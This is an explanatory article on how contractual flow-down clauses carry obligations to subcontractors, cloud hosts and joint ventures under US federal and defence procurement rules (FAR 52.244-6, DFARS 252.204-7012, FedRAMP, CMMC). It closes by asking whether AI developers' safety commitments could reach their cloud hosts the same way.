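# Flow-Down Clauses: How Obligations Reach Subcontractors, Cloud Partners and Joint Ventures, and Whether AI Safety Commitments Could Follow

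## What is a flow-down clause, and why is one needed?

A flow-down clause is a contract term that requires a party to put the same term, or an equivalent one, into its own contracts with the companies that do part of the work. Governments use these clauses to apply rules on security, labour and fraud to suppliers they never deal with. Data-protection law uses them so that duties continue to apply to personal data as it moves between companies.

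A flow-down clause is needed because a promise binds only the company that makes it, and that company may do little of the work. *Contractual Flow-Down Clauses* (Kaye, Cuda and Wu, 2018), a review that Congress ordered, reports that in large US weapons programmes it is not unusual for the company that signs with the government to account for only 10–20% of the cost. For ships, it puts the subcontractors' share at 82–88%.

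The prime contractor is the company that contracts directly with the customer. A subcontractor's tier is the number of contracts linking it to the prime contractor. A first-tier subcontractor contracts with the prime, and a second-tier subcontractor contracts with a first-tier one.

### Privity

Lawyers call the underlying rule privity of contract. A contract generally creates rights and duties only for its parties, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in its short guide *Privity of contract and third parties*.

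Suppose a health ministry buys a patient-records system from a company called Alder. Alder hires Birch to build the database, and Birch rents storage from Cedar. The ministry's contract requires Alder to keep the records encrypted. Cedar stores them unencrypted, and thieves take them.

The ministry can sue Alder, which promised encryption, but it has no contract claim against Birch or Cedar. Alder can sue Birch only for breaking a promise in their own contract. If that contract doesn't mention encryption, Alder pays the ministry and recovers nothing from Birch. Cedar's conduct caused the loss, but Cedar has broken no promise to anyone. If Alder is insolvent, the ministry is unlikely to recover much money, even with a good claim.

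Courts apply the rule this strictly. In *KTG Hospitality, LLC v Cobra Kitchen Ventilation, Inc* (2022), decided by the Appellate Division, Second Department, a New York restaurant owner sued the firm that had installed its kitchen ventilation, alleging defective and unfinished work. The owner had paid a general contractor, who had paid the installer. The court dismissed the contract claim because, even if the owner had benefited from the work, it had no contract with the installer. A claim for unjust enrichment survived. Privity governs only contract claims, so a customer may still have a remedy under negligence law or a statute.

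Critics have long attacked the part of the privity rule that stops outsiders from enforcing a contract, Kelly observes in *Privity of Contract*, but the part that stops a contract from burdening outsiders is relatively uncontroversial. The U.S. Supreme Court applied theCONTRACT-burden principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc* (2002), where a restaurant chain tried to hold a federal anti-discrimination agency to an arbitration agreement that only an employee had signed. The Court refused because "a contract cannot bind a nonparty", as quoted in an article from the State Bar of Michigan. The agency could sue because a statute gave it that power. Unlike a legislature, a customer can put duties on a company only by getting its agreement, directly or through somebody else.

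### How the clause repeats itself

A flow-down clause gets that agreement through another company. The ministry now requires Alder to encrypt the records and to copy this whole clause into any contract under which another company handles them. Alder therefore includes the clause in its contract with Birch, which requires Birch to include it in its contract with Cedar. If Cedar then stores the records unencrypted, Birch can sue Cedar, Alder can sue Birch, and the ministry can sue Alder.

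The ministry still cannot sue Cedar, because the clause does not change privity. But Cedar has now made the promise to the company it contracts with, and every company above Cedar has a reason to check that Cedar keeps it.

Federal drafters achieve the repetition in a few words. The Department of Energy's *Part 44* (2026) sets out current subcontracting text from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rules. Its clause on commercial subcontracts requires the contractor to include the clause's terms in its own subcontracts, "including this paragraph (c)". Paragraph (c) imposes this requirement, so subcontractors must in turn include it in their own subcontracts.

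However, each company has to write the clause into its own contracts. If Birch leaves it out, Cedar owes nothing and has no reason to bind anyone below it. Blank Rome's *Flow-Down Clauses*, a law firm's guide, explains that in federal work the government looks only to the prime contractor, so a prime that left the clause out is responsible for its subcontractor's failure but cannot demand that the subcontractor comply.

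### Mandatory clauses and protective ones

Some flow-downs are mandatory, meaning that a law or the customer's contract requires the prime to pass them on. A contributor to Wifcon, a site for people who work in federal contracting, points out that the rules do not compel the subcontractor to accept the clause. A supplier can refuse it and risk losing the job. The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) regarding the implementation of DFARS Subpart 204.73* (2020), which explains the department's cybersecurity clause, states that if a subcontractor will not agree to the clause, the protected information must stay off the subcontractor's systems.

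Primes add other clauses to protect themselves. Maynard Nexsen's *Subcontractor Flow Downs and Compliance* gives the example of termination for convenience, a customer's right to cancel without anyone being at fault. No rule requires a prime to pass this clause on, but a prime that omits it can lose its own contract and still owe its subcontractors for work the customer no longer wants.

Crowell & Moring's *Be Careful What You Wish For* describes a "kitchen sink" approach, in which cautious primes pass down many or all of their clauses. In one weapons programme that Kaye and colleagues examined, the prime contract contained 123 FAR clauses; 70 of them reappeared in the subcontracts, and the prime's standard terms added another 27. In a second programme, the subcontracts contained 50% more FAR clauses than the prime contract. The reviewers found no clear misuse, but they looked only at first-tier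 subcontracts in five programmes, and suppliers at that tier tend to be experienced defence firms that can negotiate. A small company three tiers down may well fare differently.

### Five choices in every flow-down

The drafter of a flow-down clause must decide what triggers it, which duties it passes down, how many tiers it reaches, what proof of compliance the lower company must provide, and who can enforce it.

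The trigger is the fact about a subcontract that requires the clause to be included. It can be the subcontract's size. SamSearch's *FAR 52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* reproduces the codified clause, under which a business-ethics clause passes only into subcontracts that exceed a set value and run for more than 120 days. The trigger can also be what the supplier handles. The Department of Defense's cybersecurity clause passes down when the subcontractor's work involves protected defence information or support that the department considers operationally critical. The prime decides whether the information it hands on still needs protection.

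Which duties pass to a subcontractor depends partly on the clause's wording. Rizzo and Dixon (2024), in *Mandatory FAR Flow Down Clauses and Best Practices*, distinguish clauses that a contractor must copy word for word from those where it need only include "the substance of this clause". Identical wording keeps the duty from weakening as it passes down the chain, but it can suit a small supplier badly. If only the substance is required, each company can adapt the text, and after four companies have done so, the term may not mean what the customer intended.

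Even a clause passed on word for word needs some editing, because the parties change. The Department of Defense wants its clause passed on "without alteration, except to identify the parties". But replacing "government" with "contractor" throughout a clause on patents or data rights would give the prime contractor a licence meant for the government. The business-ethics clause requires a subcontractor to report suspected fraud to the agency's inspector general, and a careless substitution would send the report to the prime contractor, which may be the company at fault.

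A drafter can limit the clause to the first tier by leaving out the self-copying sentence, or include it so that the clause reaches lower tiers. Kaye and colleagues note that federal flow-downs can in theory reach an unlimited number of tiers. A prime usually knows about far fewer, since it has no contract with anyone below the first tier and so no contractual right to ask them questions unless the clause creates one.

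A signature can be the only proof of compliance required. In 2020 the Department of Defense treated signing the contract as the contractor's statement that it complied, and did not recognise certificates from outside assessors. Federal construction work requires a form, according to SamSearch, on which each covered subcontractor acknowledges that its subcontract includes the required labour clauses. The form is due within 14 days of the prime contract's award. It is evidence that the clauses reached the subcontractor, but not that anyone obeys them. Stronger requirements include an attestation (a company's own signed statement that it complies) or an audit right, which lets the other party inspect records, systems or premises.

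Enforcement falls by default to the company one step up the contract chain, and the US government mostly prefers to leave it there. Under the Department of Energy text, its contracting officers may not consent to a subcontract that would oblige them to deal directly with the subcontractor. They keep some indirect control because they can require the prime contractor to seek consent before it places certain subcontracts. This arrangement spares the government thousands of disputes, but it relies on the prime to enforce the terms, and a prime that depends on a particular supplier may not enforce them strictly.

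### Assignment, guarantees and third-party rights

Three other legal devices also extend a contract's reach, and each does a different job.

Assignment transfers a contract, or the rights under it, to someone else. If Alder transferred its whole contract to another company with the ministry's agreement, the ministry would have a new counterparty and Alder could leave. In a flow-down, Alder would remain the ministry's contractor. The Department of Defense tells contractors that outsourcing their computer systems does not transfer their responsibilities, and they remain answerable if the outside firm falls short. Courts also do not readily infer an assignment. In a case ConstructionRisk reports, a building owner terminated its general contractor and then paid a subcontractor's outstanding balance. The owner argued that the payment had created a direct contract with the subcontractor. The court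 disagreed, partly because the general contractor had never assigned the subcontract.

A guarantee is a promise to answer for someone else's failure. Alder's parent company might guarantee Alder's performance, which would give the ministry a second and perhaps richer company to sue. That helps the ministry if Alder becomes insolvent, but it doesn't require Cedar to encrypt anything.

A third-party beneficiary is someone outside a contract who may enforce a term because the contract or the law gives them that right. Under New York's narrow test, as the Appellate Division, Second Department stated it, either the outsider must be the only one who could recover for the breach, or the contract's language must make clear that the parties meant to let the outsider enforce it. The restaurant owner's claim failed even though the subcontract mentioned the owner, in a clause by which the installer agreed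 to cover the owner's liabilities. Even an intended beneficiary of a government contract may be unable to sue. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had agreed with the federal government to cap their prices for certain clinics and hospitals. The county, which ran several of these, alleged overcharging, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the county could not sue on the agreements.

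English law makes it easier for an outsider to enforce a contract. As HSF Kramer explains, a 1999 Act lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider and nothing shows that the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. English builders also use collateral warranties, which are separate contracts in which a contractor makes promises directly to an outsider, such as a future tenant.

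Third-party rights relax only the part of privity that limits who can enforce a contract. They could let the ministry sue Cedar, but only over something Cedar had promised. Third-party rights and flow-down clauses therefore work best together. The flow-down clause obtains Cedar's promise, and another term in the same contract lets the ministry enforce it.

### Cloud hosts and joint ventures

All of this assumes that each company in the chain is recognisably a subcontractor and will negotiate. A cloud host, which rents out computers that other companies use to store data or to train and run AI models, may not meet either condition. Hosts commonly sell to very many customers on standard terms that few customers can change.

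Whether a host is a subcontractor is debatable. The general FAR definition is broad enough to cover any vendor that supplies services to or for a prime contractor. But for the rules on reporting first-tier subcontracts, *4.1701 Definitions* excludes supplier agreements, such as long-term arrangements that benefit several contracts, and a cloud account often resembles one of those. National Law Review's *A Practical Guide to Determining Who Is a 'Subcontractor' Under the FAR* (2026) advises that companies providing general IT infrastructure are not automatically subcontractors. It offers two screening questions, which lead to opposite conclusions for an AI developer that rents its computers. The developer usually could not perform the government contract without the host, which suggests that the host is a subcontractor. But it would certainly still need the host if the government contract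 disappeared, which suggests that the host is an ordinary supplier.

The same doubt arises in defence contracting. Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Clarifies DFARS Cybersecurity Requirements* (2017) reported that the full cybersecurity clause had to flow down to a cloud provider only if the provider counted as a subcontractor for the contract in question. Even so, cloud hosts are familiar with flow-downs. Google Cloud's *United States Public Sector Flowdown Requirements* is a standard list of federal clauses that Google imposes on companies that provide it with subprocessing services.

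A joint venture is usually a separate company owned by two or more parents, and a parent's shareholding does not make the venture a party to the parent's contracts. A flow-down clause also needs a purchase contract to carry it. The FAR closes part of this gap by treating transfers of commercial products and services between a contractor's affiliates as subcontracts, but if a venture sells nothing to its parent, there is no subcontract in which the parent could include the clause.

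Both cases matter for AI developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the tests, safeguards and security the developers will apply as their models become more capable. A framework may promise to protect model weights while they are stored on a host's machines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A published policy is not ordinarily a contract with anyone, so there may be no initial contract from which obligations could flow down.

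## How do mandatory flow-downs work in US federal contracts?

US purchasing officials have specified, clause by clause, which duties a contractor must pass to its suppliers. For commercial products and services, which include most software and cloud computing, the main list is in one FAR clause, codified as *52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025).

### The list in FAR 52.244-6

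The list covers 24 other FAR clauses that the contractor must insert in its commercial subcontracts. Nine deal with labour, including human trafficking and jobs for veterans and disabled workers. Six deal with security, including bans on Kaspersky software, a ByteDance app and certain telecommunications equipment. Four concern integrity, such as protection for whistleblowers. The other five cover subjects such as privacy training and the use of US-flagged ships.

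Some clauses, including the Kaspersky and ByteDance bans, apply to subcontracts of any size. Others apply only under certain conditions. The business-ethics clause, for instance, currently has a value threshold of several million dollars. One whistleblower clause doesn't apply to contracts of the Department of Defense, NASA or the Coast Guard. A clause promoting small businesses applies only where the subcontractor could itself subcontract some of the work.

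For seven entries, the contractor has to read the listed clause to find out when it must be passed down. For example, the clause on basic protection of information systems must be passed down if the supplier's systems may hold non-public information connected with the contract. It exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are goods the government buys in the same form as everybody else.

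The list can also be out of date. The codified text still includes an equal-opportunity clause and a minimum-wage clause based on Executive Orders 11246 and 14026, which President Trump revoked in early 2025. A contractor that copied the list mechanically would pass down duties that the government has stopped enforcing.

A contractor may add "a minimal number of additional clauses necessary to satisfy its contractual obligations". The rule sets no numerical limit, and it is hard to see who would enforce it, because the government suffers little if a supplier accepts too many clauses, and a supplier that objects can usually only negotiate or turn down the work.

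The clause also requires contractors to include it in subcontracts, so a first-tier subcontractor receives the whole list and must check whether each entry applies to its own suppliers.

### Transfers inside a corporate group

The clause defines "subcontract" to include transfers between affiliates and between a company's own divisions, at every tier. Without that definition, a prime contractor could give the work to a subsidiary, record it as an internal transfer and argue that no subcontract existed to carry the clauses. SamSearch therefore advises companies to review purchasing and manufacturing arrangements within their own groups.

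The definition also protects affiliates. The current text of FAR Part 44, which covers subcontracting, bars contracting officers from requiring a contractor to apply an unlisted clause to any affiliate that furnishes commercial products or services. An agency that wanted to extend a new security duty to a contractor's cloud subsidiary would normally have to get that duty added to the list first.

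### An example with three companies

Suppose that Alder, the records company from the earlier example, now has a $60 million contract with a US civilian agency to build a custom patient-records system over three years. The agency reimburses Alder's costs. Birch provides the database as a commercial service for a fixed price of $12 million over two years. Birch rents extra storage from Cedar for 90 days, for $300,000, while it moves the old records across. Cedar does all its work itself.

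| Clause | What triggers it | Alder's subcontract with Birch | Birch's subcontract with Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business ethics (52.203-13) | Value above the threshold and more than 120 days | Yes | No, too small and too short |
| Whistleblower rights (52.203-17) | Any civilian contract outside the listed exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Basic safeguarding of systems (52.204-21) | Non-public contract information on the supplier's systems | Yes | Yes, unless the storage counts as an off-the-shelf item |
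| Kaspersky ban (52.204-23) | None | Yes | Yes |
| Small-business opportunities (52.219-8) | Further subcontracting is possible | Yes | No |
| Private security abroad (52.225-26) | Security work outside the United States | No | No |
| FAR 52.244-6 itself | None | Yes | Yes |

Birch has to repeat the analysis for Cedar, because a clause that binds Birch may not apply to a smaller contract. But contract size is a poor guide to risk. Cedar's contract is worth half a percent of Alder's, yet Cedar may hold every patient's records for 90 days. Cedar is not subject to the ethics clause, which would have required it to report suspected fraud, but it is subject to the safeguarding clause, which applies because of the information Cedar holds.

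### When a required clause is missing

If Alder leaves the safeguarding clause out of Birch's subcontract, Alder breaches its contract with the agency. Birch then has only whatever duties a statute places on it directly.

Courts can sometimes repair a similar omission in the prime contract. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army cancelled a contract for housing at Fort Polk, Louisiana, because it was deactivating the base. The contract lacked the standard clause allowing the government to terminate for its own convenience, and the contractor's side claimed the profits it had expected to earn. The Court of Claims held that procurement regulations required the clause and had the force of law. It therefore read the clause into the contract and denied the claim for expected profits.

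This became known as the Christian doctrine. Later courts limited it to mandatory clauses that express a significant or deeply ingrained strand of procurement policy. In *K-Con, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), the Federal Circuit used it to read bonding requirements into construction contracts the Army had issued on a form for commercial items. A contractor whose prime contract omits a mandatory clause can't safely assume that the clause doesn't apply.

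The doctrine fits subcontracts poorly. It rests on the idea that government officials cannot contract outside the regulations and that those who deal with them should know this, but a purchase order between two private companies involves no government official. In *Energy Labs, Inc. v. Edwards Engineering, Inc.* (2015), a federal district court in Illinois refused to use the doctrine to read a Buy American requirement into a private supply contract.

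A court in Washington reached the opposite result in *UPMC Braddock v. Harris* (2013), holding that three hospitals were bound by equal-opportunity clauses missing from their contracts with a health plan for federal employees. A Department of Labor regulation made the equal-opportunity clause part of every covered subcontract, even if it was not written in. An appeal court later vacated the ruling as moot, so it has little force as precedent. The case still suggests how a legislature or regulator could protect a flow-down against careless drafting, by making the duty apply even when the contract omits it, which a private customer cannot do.

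The doctrine could even make things worse for a prime contractor. If a court reads a flow-down clause into Alder's contract, Alder becomes responsible for not passing it on, while Birch is still not bound by it.

### Powers the government has without a contract

The agency cannot sue Birch or Cedar for breach, but it can put pressure on Alder, and one of its powers applies directly to Birch and Cedar.

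Alder may need the contracting officer's consent before it signs certain subcontracts. The Department of Energy's text of the consent clause requires this mainly when officials have not reviewed and approved the contractor's purchasing system. On a civilian cost-reimbursement contract, a fixed-price subcontract then needs consent if it exceeds either 5% of the contract's estimated cost or the simplified acquisition threshold, which has been $350,000 since October 2025. Birch's $12 million subcontract exceeds both. On defence contracts, the higher of the two figures applies. That figure is $3 million on a $60 million contract, so a $1 million subcontract would need consent if the contract were with a civilian agency but not if it were with the Department of Defense.

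But consent is a weak check on flow-downs. The contractor must tell the contracting officer who the subcontractor is, what it will do and how the parties agreed the price, but doesn't have to list the subcontract's clauses. Consent doesn't mean that the government accepts the subcontract's terms, unless the officer specifically says so. The consent clause is also not on the list in 52.244-6, so Birch doesn't need consent before hiring Cedar. And the requirement doesn't apply when the prime contract is for a commercial product or service, as an agency's purchase of a widely sold AI model normally would be.

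Purchasing-system reviews cover a contractor's practices across many subcontracts. Under the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* text, the contracting officer must withhold or withdraw approval of a purchasing system if it has major weaknesses or the contractor consistently fails to comply. Approval removes the need for consent to most subcontracts, so losing it slows a contractor's purchasing.

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, ties these reviews to flow-downs much more closely. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44*, in force since 1 February 2026, sets 24 criteria for an acceptable purchasing system. One is that all applicable purchase orders and subcontracts contain all flow-down clauses and any other clauses needed to carry out the prime contract. Another requires the contractor to notify the government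 when awarding subcontracts with clauses that allow government audits, and to make sure those audits happen.

If reviewers find a material weakness, the contractor has 30 days to respond to the initial determination. If the weakness remains in the final determination, the contracting officer disapproves the system, and the contractor has 45 days to correct the weakness or submit an acceptable plan to correct it. If the contract contains a separate clause on business systems, the officer also withholds part of the contractor's payments. The codified version of that clause sets the withholding at 5% of payments for one defective system and caps the total at 10% across all systems.

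The definition of a material weakness comes from accounting. A weakness is material if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement of information will not be prevented or detected. One clause missing from one purchase order might not qualify, but a standard template that omitted the clause from every order would fit the definition much more easily. The power therefore works best against large contractors with sloppy systems, and the department normally considers a review only when a contractor's expected government sales exceed $50 million a year.

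Termination is a blunter remedy. An agency can usually terminate a fixed-price contract for default if the contractor fails to perform one of its terms and doesn't cure the failure after notice. But terminating Alder's whole contract because one clause is missing from Birch's would leave the agency without its records system, so the threat is hard to believe unless the omission has caused serious harm.

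Debarment excludes a company from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. It does not require privity, because the FAR's debarment rules also cover companies that receive subcontracts or might be expected to. An agency could therefore debar Cedar if it had a cause such as fraud or a serious failure to perform. Debarment is meant to protect the government rather than punish past conduct. It provides no compensation for stolen records, and it has little effect on a supplier with hardly any federal business.

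### The overhaul since 2025

In April 2025 an executive order directed officials to keep only FAR provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began by publishing model texts. Agencies adopted them through class deviations, authorised departures from the purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts. The new Part 44 appeared in September 2025.

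It heavily cut the instructions for supervising subcontractors. A comparison of the old and new texts, posted that month by the law firm Schwabe, shows the removal of 13 questions that contracting officers had to consider before consenting to a subcontract. One was whether the contractor had properly translated the prime contract's technical requirements into the subcontract, which is close to asking whether the right duties had flowed down. The new text also drops the general rule that triggered a look at contractors with more than $25 million in expected government sales and, as the General Services Administration (GSA) notes in its summary, a list of 11 areas that purchasing-system reviews had to examine.

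Contracting officers can still do nearly everything they could before, but they have fewer instructions about when to do it. The Department of Labor's *Class Deviation for FAR Part 44 in Support of Executive Order 14275* records no change to the text of the consent clause. The first version of the new Part 44 dropped the section on withdrawing a purchasing system's approval, but it was back by April 2026. Without the checklist, an overworked officer might never ask about flow-downs, though a diligent one may not need the reminder.

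For commercial suppliers, the main change is that the new text forbids contracting officers to require any clause that 52.244-6 doesn't list. Under the old Part 44, a clause could be compulsory if it carried out a law or executive order, or fitted customary commercial practice, and agencies could add clauses to reflect their own statutes. The new text removes those principles. It also puts 52.244-6 into prime contracts for commercial products and services, which the old rule had left out.

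The list can be amended quickly. According to the Department of Energy's *PF 2025-68 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 44* (2025), the department's model text changed on 2 April 2026 to reflect a deviation to 52.244-6.

Formal rulemaking has moved more slowly. On 23 June 2026, the FAR Council published proposed rules for 20 parts of the FAR. One would create a new flow-down for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not classified. According to Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026), subcontractors would report incidents directly to the government and also notify the contracting officer and the company one tier up. The government would therefore receive reports from companies with which it has no contract, without waiting for higher-tier contractors to pass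 them on.

Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the council is also considering renumbering every clause. This would help readers tell old clauses from new ones, but contractors would have to revise any standard subcontracts that cite clauses by number. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) describes another proposal, for officials to review the rules with public input at least every four years.

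The FAR Council proposed the rule for Part 44 on 18 September 2026, in its second set of proposals. Comments closed on 19 October, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and the council gave no date for final rules. At the start of December, Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) still listed only the two sets, with the last set expected before the end of the year. For now, the class deviations govern most new contracts, while the older text remains in the published code. A subcontractor has to check which version its prime contractor is using.

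### Clause 52.222-90

A class deviation can add duties as quickly as it removes them. Law360's *Top Gov't Contracting Policies Of 2026* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the Trump administration directed agencies to bar contractors from diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) activities. Clause 52.222-90, dated April 2026, made that policy a contract term for contractors and subcontractors at every tier. The clause came at most four months after the direction, whereas the overhaul of Part 44 still had no final rule more than a year after the model text appeared.

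The government could act quickly because it imposed the term as a customer, through its contracts. Its contractors then passed the term on to companies that officials may never have heard of. A regulation that bound every supplier directly would ordinarily need a statute and a public comment period. An administration could use the same route to extend AI safety duties to suppliers quickly, and a later administration could remove them just as fast.

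However, a newly published clause enters an existing prime contract only when the agency adds it, usually by a modification that the contractor accepts. The contractor and the companies below it then have to amend their own subcontracts. A chain with four tiers of subcontractors needs four further agreements after the prime contractor signs.

### The case against passing down too much

With rules changing this often, a cautious prime contractor may send its suppliers every clause. Critics object that this is costly for the companies least able to afford it. A supplier like Cedar, with one $300,000 federal job, would have to read dozens of clauses, work out which ones apply, price the risk and pass the terms on to its own suppliers. A commercial company can decide the sale isn't worth the trouble, and the government loses access to its product. SamSearch warns that unnecessary government terms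 make negotiations harder and can conflict with the policy of buying on commercial terms. GovWin IQ's *Small Business Subcontracting Implications Under Revised FAR Part 44* argues that the shorter rules should make it easier for small firms to compete for subcontracts.

Prime contractors have serious reasons to include more clauses than the rules require. If they leave out a required clause, they can lose approval of their purchasing system and, in defence work, part of their payments, and courts are unlikely to add the missing clause later. They face no comparable penalty for including too many. Many clauses also apply only under conditions they specify, so an irrelevant one may impose no duty on the supplier.

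That last point is weaker than it looks, because the supplier still has to find out which clauses apply, and the prime contractor is better placed to know. Alder has the agency's contract, knows what information it is handing over and could prepare a table like the one above for each type of subcontract. The cost to suppliers is largely unmeasured, especially for small firms below the first tier, where the objection is strongest. But the incentives are clear. As long as reviewers penalise only omissions, contractors will tend to include too many clauses, despite the provision in 52.244-6 for a minimal number.

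## How do US defence security rules reach suppliers and cloud hosts?

Defence contracts carry their own, more demanding information security clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It is part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the FAR. The clause reaches subcontractors through an ordinary flow-down, and cloud hosts through a separate route that applies whether or not the host counts as a subcontractor.

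### What the clause protects and requires

The clause protects "covered defense information". This is unclassified information, such as engineering drawings or source code with a military use, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard. It must also be linked to the contract, either because the department identified it and handed it over or because the contractor collected, developed or stored it while doing the work. A drawing that the contractor produces itself can therefore be covered.

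Any unclassified computer system that holds this information needs "adequate security", whether the contractor owns the system or someone else runs it for the contractor. The contractor's own systems must at least meet NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on matters such as access, record-keeping and encryption. A contractor that wants to skip or replace a requirement must apply in writing, and the department's chief information officer decides.

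The codified clause refers to whichever version of the standard is in effect when the department invites bids. NIST has published Revision 3, but the clause text the Department of War adopted by class deviation in June 2026 names Revision 2. Without the deviation, a new revision would have changed the duties in every later contract and its subcontracts before the department had updated its own assessments.

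Paragraphs (c) to (g) deal with cyber incidents. A contractor that discovers one must look for evidence of compromise, identify the affected computers, data and user accounts, and report the incident to the department within 72 hours of discovery. It must send the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center any malicious software it isolates. It must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, in case the department asks for them, and give investigators access to further information or equipment on request.

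An "incident" includes a potentially adverse effect on a system, so the 72-hour reporting period can start before anyone knows whether data has left. Companies might be tempted to wait for certainty or keep quiet. The department tries to discourage this with a rule that contracting officers must not treat a report, by itself, as evidence of poor security.

### How the clause reaches a subcontractor

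Paragraph (m), which requires its own inclusion in subcontracts, applies to any subcontract that involves covered information or operationally critical support, regardless of value, including subcontracts for commercial services.

Suppose Alder wins a contract to write maintenance software for a Navy aircraft, and the Navy gives it controlled drawings of the engine. Birch writes one module and needs six of the drawings. Alder must put the clause into Birch's subcontract even if the work is worth only $5,000. But if Alder can describe the module without passing on controlled details, it can leave the clause out. Withholding those details saves Birch a large compliance bill and is also the safest way to handle the drawings.

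If hackers break into Birch's computers, Birch reports directly to the department, as subcontractors would under the FAR Council's proposed rule. Birch gives Alder only the incident number the department assigns, and a company below Birch would likewise give its number to the company above it. Alder may learn little about the breach, because the clause doesn't entitle it to the report.

The system depends on people recognising covered information. Contractors have complained to the Pentagon about inconsistent marking, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). If officials fail to mark a drawing, Alder may send it to Birch without the clause. Marking everything would force Birch to protect material that isn't sensitive.

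### The separate route for cloud hosts

Suppose Alder keeps the drawings on storage it rents from Cedar. The clause treats Cedar differently from Birch. Alder must "require and ensure" that Cedar meets security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's scheme for approving cloud services, and the Moderate baseline is the middle of its three main sets of security controls. Alder must also ensure that Cedar complies with the incident duties in paragraphs (c) to (g). A different DFARS clause applies when a host runs a system on the government's behalf.

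Alder could satisfy "require" with a term in its contract with Cedar, but "ensure" makes Alder answerable for the result. If Cedar signs the term and then falls short, Alder has still broken its own promise to the Navy.

A prime contractor is also responsible for its subcontractors, but Birch takes on the entire clause, applies NIST SP 800-171 and deals with the department directly. Cedar takes on only the parts that Alder gets it to agree to, and Alder, as the customer, remains responsible for ensuring the outcome.

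The practical argument for this arrangement is that a host runs the same machines for many customers and is unlikely to rewrite its security for one of them. It can meet a government standard once and show the result to all of them. The rule also gives the contractor a strong reason to choose its host carefully.

The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) treats controlled information as still controlled after it is encrypted. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accordingly tells customers that a host must meet the Moderate baseline even if the controlled information it stores is encrypted.

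### What counts as equivalent

For years contractors had little guidance on what "equivalent" meant, and many relied on a host's own claim. A Pentagon memorandum of 21 December 2023, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024), gave two ways to satisfy the rule. The host can hold a FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate or High level, or an outside assessor can confirm that the service meets every control in the Moderate baseline.

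The second option demands a lot of proof. Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo*, an article by a firm that helps contractors move to Microsoft's government cloud, quotes a requirement for "100 percent compliance" with the latest baseline, as judged by an assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The evidence consists of a system security plan, an assessment plan, the assessor's report and a plan of action for problems found later through monitoring. It includes yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and monthly scans. Before the service can count as equivalent, the host has to fix every problem the assessor finds.

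JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors* notes that the department's earlier informal guidance called for far less evidence. A contractor whose host already holds a FedRAMP authorisation doesn't have to assemble this proof, which is a reason to prefer authorised hosts.

Under the memorandum, the contractor must also approve the host's service for its own use, check the evidence and confirm that the host has an incident response plan. If the service is compromised, the contractor is responsible for reporting it. Edwards (2024) reported in *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Offerings* that the Pentagon's assessment centre can examine the same evidence.

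A small machine shop may therefore have to judge the security file of one of the world's largest companies. Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office 365 for government work, had no FedRAMP authorisation of its own until December 2024. Before then, *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?*, a post by a Microsoft employee (carleysalmon, 2024), explained how contractors could request access to the company's evidence. A contractor that found a weakness in the file could probably have done little except move its data elsewhere.

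The memorandum appears to be still in force. Smith (2025), in *DOD Memo Seeks Wider FedRAMP Door for Cloud Contractors*, reports that the Pentagon's chief information security officer planned a meeting with industry in early 2025 to "clarify the memo", and there is no sign that the department later withdrew it. *FedRAMP Equivalency for CMMC* (2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Secureframe, still treated it as current in March 2026. The underlying duty is certainly still in force, because the June 2026 text of the clause repeats the cloud paragraph unchanged.

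The standard for cloud hosts can change. In 2026 FedRAMP announced new consolidated rules and warned that it would revoke the certification of services that don't follow them. A contractor's host could therefore lose its authorisation, and the contractor would then have to obtain the full proof of equivalence or move its data.

### CMMC and the required level

The department long relied on contractors' word that they met NIST SP 800-171. In 2020 it set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether they did, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The first two levels mostly check whether companies meet requirements they already have under other clauses. Level 3 adds requirements meant to protect against attackers with the skill and patience of a foreign intelligence service.

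| Level | Information on the system | Requirements | Assessor, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, which is not public but needs only basic protection | The FAR's basic safeguarding clause | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 from NIST SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that needs the strongest protection | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | The government, every three years |

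At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The status applies to particular computer systems, and a company can't use any other system for the contract's protected information. A joint venture can therefore rely on its members' assessed systems, as long as the work stays on them.

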